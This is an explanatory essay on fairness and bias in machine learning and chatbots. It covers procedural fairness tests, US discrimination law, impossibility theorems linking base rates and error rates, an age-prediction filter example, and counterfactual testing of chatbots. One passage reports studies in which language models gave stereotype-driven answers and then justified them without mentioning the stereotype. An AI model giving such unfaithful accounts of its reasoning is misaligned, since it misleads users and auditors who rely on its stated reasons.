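Wang and colleagues mostly describe the model's logic with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. For example, if the average applicant has a 60% predicted chance of repaying a loan and one applicant has a 75% chance, SHAP might add 20 points for income and subtract 5 for debt. The researchers find 100 pairs of similar people from the two groups and test whether the explanations differ between the groups. The test produces a p-value, a number from 0 to 1 that is low when chance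 alone would rarely produce such a large difference. They call a model procedurally unfair if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

Across eight real datasets and one artificial one, models built to be unfair scored close to 0 on the test, and most of those built to be fair scored close to 1. The exception was a fair model trained on a German credit dataset, which scored only 0.525 because the dataset had too few people to make good matches.

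An ordinary model trained on the COMPAS data, with race among its inputs, had a fair process by this measure but an unfair outcome. It scored 0.619, so the test found no significant difference in how it reached predictions for African American defendants and for others. Yet the share predicted to reoffend differed between the two groups by 23.9 percentage points, compared with 13.2 points in the data.

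A high p-value, however, means only that the test failed to detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. In the researchers' own trials, tests on only a few pairs missed unfairness that tests on larger samples detected. *Algorithmic Fairness* also points out that the measure depends on the explanation method, though Wang and colleagues got very similar results from three methods on simpler models.

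### Comparing whole groups

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, propose a stricter definition, which they call equal treatment. They compare all the explanations for one group with all those for the other, without first matching similar people. In symbols, the requirement is

$$S(f, X) \perp Z,$$

which means that the explanations $S$ of model $f$'s predictions are statistically independent of the group $Z$. To test it, they train a second model to guess a person's group from the explanation alone. If it does better than chance, the first model fails.

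This test can detect biases that cancel out. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group on one input and penalises it on another, so the group's results look the same as everyone else's even though the model treats its members differently.

But the definition also rules out some models that many people would call fair. Mougan and colleagues prove that a model that passes must also satisfy statistical parity, so a model fails whenever the groups' results differ, even if it applies one rule to everybody.

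Suppose a lender scores everyone on income alone, and the men who apply earn more on average. The lender would fail the test of Mougan and colleagues, because the second model could guess an applicant's sex better than chance from how many points income added to the score. It would pass the test of Wang and colleagues, because a man and a woman with the same income get the same score for the same reason. Mougan and colleagues wanted to capture the liberal idea that people should get equal treatment whatever the outcomes, but their definition never counts a process as fair if the groups end up with different results. A failed test is still a useful warning, but someone then has to find out whether the model or the applicants' circumstances caused it.

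### How process affects outcome

The most systematic comparison of the two kinds of fairness is *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues. They trained small neural networks on one artificial dataset and six real ones, which covered topics such as income, loan default and reoffending, and ran each experiment ten times.

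Penalizing models during training for reasoning differently about similar people from different groups raised the average process score from 0.158 to 0.917 and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Outcomes also became more equal, with the average gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions falling from 19.1 to 12.2 points. For COMPAS, however, the gap grew from 23.9 to 26.1 points as the process became fairer.

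The researchers then varied the data and the process separately. They made unbiased versions of the real datasets by removing the information about group membership. In some experiments, they then randomly assigned people to made-up groups and trained a model to treat those groups differently.

| Training data | Process | Gap between groups (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Fair | 0.2 to 5.3 |
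| Biased | Fair | 0.4 to 26.1 |
| Unbiased | Unfair | 12.4 to 46.6 |
| Biased | Unfair | 14.6 to 34.2 |

Models with a fair process gave nearly equal outcomes every time when trained on unbiased data. When trained on biased data, they still had relatively small outcome gaps on five of the seven datasets, but gaps of more than 20 points on the other two. The researchers conclude that an unfair process matters more than biased data. That comparison is weak because they chose how unfair to make their unfair models, and less unfair models could have produced a smaller effect.

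The two sources of unfairness can also cancel each other out. When the data favoured one group and the researchers gradually biased the model toward the other, the gap in outcomes first shrank and then grew again. Similarly, when they trained models to equalise outcomes, all three methods narrowed the gap, but they did so by making the models favour the disadvantaged group, and the process scores stayed near zero. On COMPAS and a set of law school records, models that had passed the process test failed it after this training.

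The process score doesn't show whether favouring the disadvantaged group is a fault, because that depends on the reason for the original gap. If past discrimination distorted the data, favouring the group may correct an error, but if the data were accurate, the same adjustment would treat equally qualified people differently.

### What lawyers mean by procedure

Xiang and Raji (2019) argue in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* that reducing procedural fairness to a model's inputs is "narrow and misguided" and misunderstands the legal idea. In law, procedural justice concerns the institutions around a decision, including whether people can contest it and whether those in charge took proper care. Wang and Mougan, with their colleagues, later shifted the focus from a model's inputs to its reasoning, but examining a model's reasoning is still very different from giving people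 a hearing or an appeal.

The objection is right about what the measures leave out. A defendant whom COMPAS rates as high-risk may want to show that their record of past offences is wrong. Knowing that the model weighs past offences the same way for everyone doesn't help them do that.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach would add that the measures can be wrong about which people are similar. They describe a single mother who really is a high credit risk because a lack of affordable childcare has left gaps in her employment. A lending algorithm treats her like someone with the same credit risk and no such disadvantage. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think these cases are morally different, so treating them alike is a procedural failure. Others would say that the lender has applied a fair rule and that the injustice lies in the lack of childcare. Either way, a person has to judge whether the two cases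 are relevantly similar, because the distance $d_x$ in the formula only reflects what its designers thought relevant.

An AI company could answer much of the legal objection by giving users some of the protections that people expect from an institution. It could tell them when it has adapted an answer to something about them, and let them turn this off. For decisions with serious consequences, it could keep records and offer an appeal to a human with the authority to change the result. The protections should depend on what is at stake, so a request for a recipe would not need an appeal process.

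The statistical tests could then serve as evidence in a complaint or an audit, but they wouldn't settle either one. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) argues that explanations produced after the fact cannot certify a process as fair. It cites experiments in which researchers built discriminatory models whose SHAP explanations did not reveal the discrimination.

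A chatbot's stated reasons are not a reliable guide to how it reached an answer. Veldanda cites a study in which models gave answers based on stereotypes and then justified them without mentioning the stereotype. Veldanda also tested whether language models explain the same decision differently to different people. Five models explained fixed decisions, such as a rejected job application, in 400 pairs of prompts that differed only in the person's apparent demographics. On average, the explanations in a pair differed in length by about 30 words. But the main test checked only whether the typical difference was above zero, regardless of which person got the longer explanation. Almost any variation in wording would pass that test, so it is poor evidence that the models favoured a group.

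### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law has two doctrines that roughly match process and outcome. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but harms one group more than others without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where the company's diploma and test requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones and had no proven connection to the job.

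Machine-learning papers often simplify the legal doctrines of disparate treatment and disparate impact. They tend to equate disparate treatment with using a protected attribute as an input, but Xiang and Raji explain that courts ask whether someone intended to discriminate, and an algorithm has no intentions. Unequal results are only the first step in a disparate-impact case. Suppose an employer's software selects 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, well below the four-fifths that federal guidelines use as a rule of thumb. The employer can still win by showing that the software serves a legitimate business need, unless the women can point to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve it as well.

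The doctrines of disparate treatment and disparate impact can conflict. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate would have been promoted. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. A developer who adjusts a model to equalise outcomes between races could face a similar claim. Xiang and Raji note that some legal scholars read the ruling narrowly, because the firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the exam.

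In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to begin repealing regulations based on it. That December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal funds. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it also applies to housing. Workers and tenants can therefore still bring their own lawsuits, though with less help from the government.

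Neither doctrine gives ordinary chatbot users much protection. Xiang and Raji explain that the Constitution mainly restrains the government, while the laws that bind private companies cover particular areas such as jobs, housing and credit. When journalists found that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by ethnic affinity, the legal cases covered only job, housing and credit advertisements, and Facebook restricted the practice only for those. Someone who gets a worse answer about science or smoking would probably have no claim under these laws.

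The legal position changes when a chatbot becomes part of a regulated service, such as when a bank uses one to handle loan applications. Race may also be an exception, because the Civil Rights Act of 1866 bars private companies from racial discrimination in contracts, and a paying subscriber has a contract. But the subscriber would have to prove that the company discriminated intentionally, which would be very difficult if the difference in treatment was an accident of training.

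### The same tutor with unequal gains

Giving people the same help can benefit them unequally. In an invented example, a school gave every student in a class the same AI maths tutor for a term. The average test score rose from 70 to 82 in the stronger half of the class and from 50 to 56 in the weaker half, so the gap between them grew from 20 points to 26.

In Rawls's terms, tutoring isn't a fair gamble, because its success can be judged apart from the procedure, by how much students learn. Giving everyone the same tutor therefore doesn't show that the result was fair. Whether the tutor was unfair depends on why weaker students gained less. If its explanations assumed skills they lacked, it failed them in the same way that the standard tax answer failed language learners, and simpler explanations would help. But if they gained less because new maths builds on old maths, the tutor may have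 served them well, and they may need more time with it.

### Equal results from an unfair process

An unfair process can also produce equal results, but such cases are easier to invent than to find, because equal results give people little reason to investigate. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get the loan, but the model gives more weight to debt for one applicant and to income for the other.

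Suppose 100 men and 100 women ask a chatbot whether to apply for a training grant. Half of each group score 8 for work experience and 4 for grades, and the other half score 4 for experience and 8 for grades. The chatbot adds each person's two scores, counting experience twice for men and grades twice for women, and tells anyone with at least 18 points to apply.

| User | Men's score | Women's score |
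|---|---|---|
| Strong experience | 2 × 8 + 4 = 20, apply | 8 + 2 × 4 = 16, don't apply |
| Strong grades | 2 × 4 + 8 = 16, don't apply | 4 + 2 × 8 = 20, apply |

The chatbot encourages 50 men and 50 women, so an auditor who compared only those totals would find nothing wrong. Yet each of the 200 users would have got the opposite advice if they had been the other sex. If experience and grades matter equally for the grant, half the users missed a chance that equally qualified people got. The auditor could find the problem by comparing the advice given to a man and a woman with the same record.

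## Can an AI system's output be free of bias?

An AI system's output can be free of a particular bias but not of every bias at once. Bias is a departure from some standard, and some reasonable standards conflict, so a system that meets one of these has to violate another. Fair treatment of users involves some of the same conflicts, so it isn't obvious whether it is harder to achieve than unbiased output.

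### Bias as a broken symmetry

The word "bias" comes from the English game of lawn bowls, as the philosopher Thomas Kelly explains in an extract from his book *Bias: A Philosophical Study* in Princeton Alumni Weekly. Makers used to put lead in one side of each ball so that it would curve when rolled.

Kelly defines a bias as a systematic departure from a norm or a standard of correctness. A referee who keeps favouring the home team is biased, but one who makes random mistakes is only incompetent. The standard is typically a symmetry, which requires treating like cases alike. A coin is biased if it doesn't land heads as often as tails, but nobody blames the coin, so Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias", which expresses criticism, from a neutral one.

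A reviewer of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this definition covers too much. Suppose a basketball referee misunderstands one rule. When a defender steps sideways into an attacker's path, the foul is the defender's, but this referee always penalises the attacker, and makes the mistake equally often against both teams. The reviewer thinks the referee is only incompetent, despite departing systematically from the rules. Kelly accepts that his account differs from ordinary usage in some cases. But one could also say that the referee is unbiased between the teams and biased in favour of defenders. Both descriptions are accurate, because the first compares the two teams and the second compares attackers with defenders.

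In *Comments on Kelly* (2025), Berker argues against the neutral sense of "bias", in which a bias need not be bad. Kelly defends that sense in *In Defense of Bias* (2025). Their dispute affects what "free of bias" means. If only bad asymmetries count as biases, unbiased output is a more modest goal, but someone has to decide which asymmetries are bad before anyone can check for them.

Some asymmetries are required. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) contrasts a lifeguard, whose job is to be impartial, with a woman at a swimming pool who has a special obligation to one of the children. Most people would find the woman callous if she gave all the children impartial consideration in an emergency. Chatbots play both roles. If a tenant wants help writing a complaint to a landlord, the chatbot should argue the tenant's side. If the tenant asks who is legally in the right, it should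 answer impartially.

### Error, inequality and process

Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, adopt Kelly's idea of symmetry and sort most AI biases into three types.

An error bias is a mismatch between a model and whatever it represents. A chatbot that overestimated everyone's tax by 5% would have one. An inequality bias is a difference in how a system treats people or data from different groups. The tax chatbot described earlier, which was less accurate for one group, has one. A process bias is a departure from an ideal way of reasoning, such as the rules of logic. Chatbots that judge the same wind-turbine policy differently depending on whether it already exists probably have one.

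The types can occur together. Waters and Honenberger describe a hotel concierge who knows that practising doctors have medical licences, notices that many guests have one, and concludes that these guests are practising doctors. Most are researchers attending a conference. The concierge has reasoned badly and so has a false picture of the guests.

Learning from examples is impossible without some bias. After the numbers 2, 4 and 6, most people expect 8, but infinitely many rules fit those three numbers and give a different fourth. A system can predict the next number only if it favours some rules over others, for example by preferring simple ones. Computer scientists call this preference an inductive bias.

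Bias can even make predictions more accurate. Leaving aside noise that no method can remove, the average squared error of a prediction method is

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Here bias is how far off the predictions are on average, and variance is how much they would change if the method had learned from different data. For example, a hypothetical method with no bias and a variance of 25 has an error of 25, while one with a bias of 2 and a variance of 9 has an error of 13 (2² + 9). Waters and Honenberger caution that most biases wouldn't help in this way, and that a method with equally low variance and less bias would be better.

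Unequal treatment can also be the purpose of a system. A hospital may use software to direct more care to patients at higher risk, and few people would call that unfair. Waters and Honenberger recommend that anyone who alleges bias name the symmetry that was broken, then explain whether breaking it was bad. NIST, the US standards agency, accepts in its guidance that no AI system can have zero risk of bias.

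### Pictures of chief executives

Removing one bias can create another. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) mentions the unresolved question of whether image searches for "CEO" should show men and women equally often or in proportion to their share of chief executives where the user lives.

Suppose 20% of a country's chief executives are women, and an image generator produces 100 pictures of a chief executive. If 20 of the pictures show women, they match women's present share, but men appear four times as often as women, which is an inequality bias. If 50 show women, both sexes appear equally often, but the pictures overstate women's present share by 30 percentage points, which is an error bias. Any number in between, such as 35, produces some of both.

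Both standards apply only to a set of pictures, because a single chief executive can't be 20% or 50% female. If a generator always drew the most typical executive, all 100 pictures would show men. Each picture would be plausible by itself, but the set would be further from both standards than one with 20 women.

Matching the share where the user lives also means that users in different countries get different pictures for the same request. Someone who wants accurate output might find this reasonable, but someone who wants identical treatment would object.

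The purpose of a request can settle some of these cases. A journalist illustrating an article about how few women run companies needs images that reflect the current share, while a school could reasonably want equal numbers of women and men on a careers poster. In *The AI Fairness Myth*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) argue for deliberate biases that favour historically disadvantaged groups, because identical treatment wrongly assumes that everyone starts from the same position. They haven't tested their proposal, and their argument suits the poster better than the article, where showing equal numbers would hide the inequality they want to correct.

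Users often don't give a purpose, so the generator needs a default. Developers can choose a sensible one and let users change it, but no default satisfies every standard. A default can also be wrong for particular requests, as in 2024, when Google's Gemini varied the race and gender of historical soldiers.

### Three tests for comparing groups

Similar conflicts arise when a system sorts people, and researchers have proved that some of these conflicts are unavoidable. Suppose a system flags people it predicts have some property, such as being under 18. Let $\hat{Y} = 1$ if the system flags a person, let $Y = 1$ if the person has the property, and let $G$ be the person's group, either $a$ or $b$.

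*Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires the system to flag the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b).$$

*Equalised odds* requires the system to be equally likely to flag people from either group who have the property, and equally likely to flag people from either group who don't:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

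*Predictive parity* requires a flag to be equally reliable for both groups. Among the people the system flags, the same share of each group must have the property:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=b).$$

Even a system that predicts a property perfectly fails demographic parity if that property is more common in one group, so many researchers reject this criterion as a general requirement. It makes more sense for benefits that everyone should be equally likely to get.

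The other two tests were at the centre of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. ProPublica had found that COMPAS failed equalised odds, and Northpointe that it satisfied predictive parity.

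Aristotle's rule that like cases should be treated alike doesn't settle the dispute. *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that the rule could mean that people who behave alike should get the same rating, or that people with the same rating should be equally likely to reoffend.

### Why the tests conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explained why COMPAS couldn't pass both tests. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and a mathematical identity links these base rates to the error rates.

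The identity uses four quantities for each group:

- $p$ is the base rate, the share of the group that has the property.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the property whom the system wrongly flags.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the property whom the system misses.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who really have the property.

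In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ have the property, and the system correctly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ of them. Another $(1-p)N$ people don't have it, and the system wrongly flags $(1-p)N \times \text{FPR}$ of those. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones must equal $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. For example, if 80% of flags are correct, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Therefore

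$$\frac{(1-p)\,\text{FPR}}{p\,(1-\text{FNR})} = \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}},$$

and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the first factor can differ between them. This factor rises with the base rate, so the group with the higher base rate has a higher FPR. The two FPRs can be equal only if the system never flags anyone wrongly, which makes PPV 1 and FPR 0, or if it flags nobody who has the property.

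Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel theorem for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three fairness conditions. The first is calibration, which means that about 70% of the people in each group who get a score of 70% have the property. The second is that people who have the property get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't have it get the same average score in both groups. A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the property is equally common in both groups, and it can nearly meet them only if one of these is nearly true. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software.

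### An age filter

Most chatbot answers don't involve predicting a fact about the user, but some services make such predictions. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. It uses signals such as the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active and their stated age. If the model predicts that the user may be a minor, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and romantic role play. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that by August 2026, OpenAI was automatically enrolling these users in a separate version of the chatbot.

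OpenAI hasn't given error rates by group in that description, so these numbers are invented. A filter checks 1,000 users from each of two language communities. Minors make up 10% of users in group A and 30% in group B. In both groups, the filter catches 80% of minors, and 80% of the users it restricts are minors.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | 100 | 300 |
| Adults | 900 | 700 |
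| Minors restricted | 80 | 240 |
| Minors missed | 20 | 60 |
| Adults wrongly restricted | 20 | 60 |
| Share of adults wrongly restricted | 2.2% | 8.6% |

Chouldechova's identity gives the same results:

$$\text{FPR}_A = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 0.8 \approx 0.022, \qquad \text{FPR}_B = \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 0.8 \approx 0.086.$$

An adult in group B is almost four times as likely to lose access to adult content as an adult in group A. Yet the filter catches the same share of minors in both groups, and a restricted user is equally likely to be a minor in either group.

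If the developer brought group B's rate down to 2.2% and restrictions still had to be right 80% of the time, the filter could catch only about 62 of the group's 300 minors. A better filter might keep catching 240 minors while wrongly restricting only about 16 adults. That would help people in group B, but restrictions would be right 94% of the time for them and 80% for group A, so the filter would fail predictive parity. The developer could also equalise the rates, without helping anybody, by wrongly restricting 57 more adults in group A.

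A more accurate filter makes the conflict less serious. If it still caught 80% of minors but 98% of restrictions were correct in both groups, it would wrongly restrict about 0.2% of adults in group A and 0.7% in group B. The ratio between the groups would be the same as before, but far fewer adults would be wrongly restricted.

Appeals can help too. OpenAI lets adults the filter has misjudged confirm their age with a selfie through Persona, an identity-checking service. If every misjudged adult used an error-free check like this, no adult in either group would remain restricted, and the filter would meet both equalised odds and predictive parity even though it still missed some minors. But adults in group B would have to prove their age almost four times as often. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were stuck in the teenage version and disliked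 having to give more personal details to leave it.

The company also has to decide which errors are worse. OpenAI defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident of someone's age, which protects more minors but also restricts more adults. This may well be the right choice for graphic violence. It would be harder to defend if the restricted version also left out useful medical facts.

### Does fairness require every test?

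The theorems make fairness impossible only if fairness requires passing all the conflicting tests. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) considers eleven statistical tests and argues that none of them, except possibly calibration, is a requirement of fairness.

In Hedden's argument, everyone in a population randomly gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then is randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts that a person's coin will land heads if the labeled chance is above 50%. It ignores the person's room, and no other method could be expected to do better. It is hard to see how this could be unfair to anyone because of their room.

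In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 60% chance and 10 have coins with a 40% chance. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. The base rates are therefore equal, but the algorithm's results still differ:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
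| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are correct | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm fails demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have a chance of heads closer to 50% and so are harder to predict. The scores are still calibrated, since 75% of people with a score of 75% get heads, and the same holds for the other scores.

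Critics reply that rooms are a poor model of race or sex. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises her and her colleagues' argument that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness tests. Hedden acknowledges that people have not been oppressed because of their room, and that the room doesn't influence how their coins land. But he needs only one fair case that fails a test to show that fairness doesn't require passing it.

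Other critics question whether fairness can be separated from people's circumstances. *Algorithmic Fairness* describes the view of Seth Lazar and Jake Stone that a model is unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for others. Lily Hu criticizes calibration, arguing that an imperfect score may mean the same thing for men and women, or for Black and white people, but it can't do so for every group a person belongs to.

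Hedden successfully argues that unequal error rates are not proof of unfairness, but he accepts that they can be evidence of it. The next step would be to find out why the age filter makes its mistakes. Perhaps adults in group B use ChatGPT at the same hours as teenagers, and no available signal distinguishes them. Or perhaps the developer trained the filter mostly on group A and could fix the problem with more data. Adults in group B would have a much stronger complaint in the second case.

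Hedden also separates the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of what people do with it. Even if the age filter were as accurate as possible, the company could still make restrictions milder or appeals easier.

### Why general-purpose models are harder

The tests described so far apply to a system that makes one kind of prediction about known groups. A large language model may draft an email, explain a disease and assess a job application for users all over the world. Anthis and colleagues argue that such a model can't be fair in general by even one of the tests researchers developed for narrower systems.

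*Fairness through unawareness* requires only that a system doesn't explicitly receive a protected attribute. A lender can try to achieve this by deleting the gender column from its data. In 2019, several married couples noticed that the wives had much lower Apple Card credit limits than their husbands. Goldman Sachs, the bank that managed the card, similarly defended itself by saying it did not base decisions on factors like gender.

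Information such as gender is harder to remove from text than from a table, where it can be deleted as a column. Anthis and colleagues imagine a story about Alice, who has an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and replacing it with "a country" loses the hint that she visited Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Writing style is even harder to neutralise, since pronouns alone can be a sign of someone's social status.

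Anthis and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT, Claude and other models easily guessed people's personal characteristics from their Reddit profiles. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that models were poor at this after a single conversation. The results may differ because a profile contains more clues than one chat, so a chatbot that remembers months of conversations could plausibly infer much more about a user.

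Even in a table, other columns can stand in for the deleted one. In an example from *Algorithmic Fairness*, hiring software that favours maths graduates is still influenced by sex if society steers men toward maths and women away from it.

Being unable to keep a chatbot unaware of users' traits matters less for fair treatment than it might seem. Sex and pregnancy can be essential to medical advice, so a chatbot that couldn't learn about them would serve many users worse. A company needs to control how the model uses such information.

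Making an AI system's output free of bias is difficult partly because different contexts impose different requirements. A lender may want a model to ignore gender, but a user who wants help with an email about sexism at work needs it to take into account how gender affects the situation. If developers removed every sensitive attribute for every purpose, the model would have too little information to be useful. Anthis and colleagues think developers would have to change how the model uses gender in one task without affecting any other, and that current methods can't do this reliably.

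The number of contexts is also a problem. With 10 populations, 100 uses and 8 protected attributes, a developer would have 8,000 combinations to check. Adding every pair of attributes, such as race and sex, would raise the total to 36,000. Results from one population also may not apply to another. If the age filter kept group A's error rates in a country where 30% of users were minors, 94% of its restrictions would be correct instead of 80%.

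Anthis and colleagues also argue that combining fair parts doesn't guarantee a fair whole. Suppose a chatbot answers a question only if one model classifies it as safe and another classifies the evidence for an answer as sufficient. Each model approves 80 of 100 questions from group A and 80 of 100 from group B, so each satisfies demographic parity. But the two models reject the same 20 questions from group A, while they reject no questions in common from group B. The chatbot therefore answers 80 questions from group A and only 60 from group B, a difference that testing either model alone would not reveal.

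Despite these arguments, Anthis and colleagues think a lot of useful work is still possible. Developers can share information about how people use their models, so that outside researchers can test realistic requests. Researchers can work with the people affected to study particular uses and the harms that matter there, instead of relying on artificial puzzles about pronouns. AI could help extend these evaluations to more contexts than people could cover by hand. A language model might also correct another model's unfair answers, though it could repeat mistakes that its developers haven't noticed.

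"Impossibility" is too strong a word for what Anthis and colleagues establish. They acknowledge that they didn't develop their argument mathematically, that new definitions of fairness might avoid the problems, and that they didn't measure how closely real systems could satisfy existing definitions. For users, the size of a gap between groups usually matters more than whether it is exactly zero. A chatbot that answered 95.0% of one group's questions correctly and 94.9% of another's would fail a strict test of equality, but few people would consider the difference a serious injustice.

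### Is unbiased output the harder target?

The main reason to think unbiased output is harder to achieve than equal treatment is that an auditor can check equal treatment by sending the same request as different users and comparing the responses. Slanted content often has no such reference point. If every user who asks for pictures of chief executives gets 35 women out of 100, comparing users reveals no problem, and someone still has to choose between the present share of women and an equal one.

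A company can also make a system treat users identically by never giving the model a user's name, location or past conversations. Two users who send the same words will then have the same chance of getting each possible answer. Withholding these details doesn't remove a slant that is present in the model's answers to everyone.

Most people who ask for unbiased answers are thinking about the content. Unbiased output could also be defined more broadly, as output that respects every relevant symmetry, including the symmetry between users with equal claims. It would then include fair treatment and be at least as hard to achieve, but only because of how it was defined.

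Tests for slanted content can also use ready-made comparisons. The wind-turbine test compared two versions of the same policy question, and an auditor could similarly swap the landlord and the tenant in a dispute. When a question has a correct answer, such as how much tax someone owes, that answer is a better reference point than the chatbot's answer to another user, which may also be wrong.

Comparing users can reveal that a chatbot tells teenagers less than adults about drugs for quitting smoking, but it can't establish whether the chatbot should do so. Judging which differences between users are relevant can be as contested as choosing the right share of women in a set of pictures.

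The impossibility theorems also apply to fair treatment. The age filter treats users differently based on a prediction about them, and as long as it restricts some adults by mistake, no adjustment can make it both equally reliable and equally error-prone for both groups. But this conflict arises only when a system has to guess something about its users. It doesn't prevent a chatbot from giving everyone who asks about a tax deduction the same correct facts in words they understand.

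Freeing output from all bias is harder than treating users fairly, because conflicting standards make it impossible. Removing one particular bias, however, can be much easier than treating every user fairly. A developer can check whether a chatbot tends to overestimate tax by comparing a thousand of its answers with the correct figures, without knowing who asked. Checking whether the chatbot serves two groups equally well requires knowing which users belong to each group, or imitating them convincingly, and then deciding which differences in the answers are justified.

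## How can unequal treatment of users be detected?

Researchers usually detect unequal treatment by sending a chatbot the same request many times as two different users and comparing the answers. They have also trained software to guess a user's group from the answer alone. Both methods can find small differences in the answers given to users who differ only in name, but real users also differ in how they write and what they ask about.

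### The counterfactual test

Sending the same request as different users is a *counterfactual test*, because it shows what the chatbot would have answered if the user had been someone else. It has four steps:

1. Fix the request, so that every user sends exactly the same words.
2. Change one identity cue, such as a stored name or a stated age.
3. Collect many answers for each version, each in a fresh chat.
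4. Compare the two sets of answers on something chosen beforehand, such as accuracy or stereotypes.

Social scientists tested people this way before anyone tested chatbots. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending thousands of fictitious job applications. Those with white-sounding names such as Emily and Greg got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names such as Lakisha and Jamal.

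The third step matters because chatbots generate text partly at random. Eloundou and colleagues illustrate this with a real request from a public collection of chats, "suggest 5 simple projects for ece". "ECE" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. When the stored name was Ashley, ChatGPT suggested education projects 48% of the time and engineering projects 52%. For Anthony, the figures were 5% and 95%.

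A tester who asked only once under each name would get the same kind of project for both about 52% of the time, and might conclude that the name made no difference. A single pair of answers can also suggest a difference that doesn't exist. If both names got education projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, Ashley would still get education and Anthony engineering in one pair of answers out of four, which looks like a stereotype, and the reverse would happen in another one out of four.

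Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes:

$$h = P(\text{stereotype}) - P(\text{reverse stereotype}).$$

If both names get education projects half the time, the score is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. With the real percentages, and counting every mismatched pair as a stereotype or a reverse stereotype, it is

$$h = (0.48 \times 0.95) - (0.52 \times 0.05) = 0.456 - 0.026 = 0.43.$$

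This is also the difference between the two users' chances of getting education projects, 0.48 − 0.05. The two figures are always equal when there are only two kinds of answer, since $p(1-q) - (1-p)q = p - q$. Most answers don't fall clearly into one of two kinds, so someone has to judge each pair.

A small test can detect a 43-point gap, but a five-point gap is much harder to distinguish from chance. If each kind of answer is about equally common, a tester needs roughly 800 answers per name before a five-point gap is twice the size of the difference that chance alone would typically produce.

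*Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, recommends controlling the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. This can reduce noise, but testers still need many answers. A tester who took only the most likely kind of answer to the ECE request would get engineering for both names and miss the gap.

Small changes in a request's wording can also affect the result. When Eloundou and colleagues changed "5 simple projects" to "some simple projects", the difference between the responses to the names disappeared. Testing a single request therefore gives only weak evidence of how a chatbot treats its users in general.

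### A million real requests

Eloundou and colleagues tested six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, on 1.1 million real requests. ChatGPT subscribers had sent the requests between late 2023 and January 2024, and software had removed personal details. A language model sorted requests into nine domains, such as employment and travel, and 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or recommending a restaurant. About 30% of the sorted requests fit one of these tasks, so the researchers also tested random requests on any topic.

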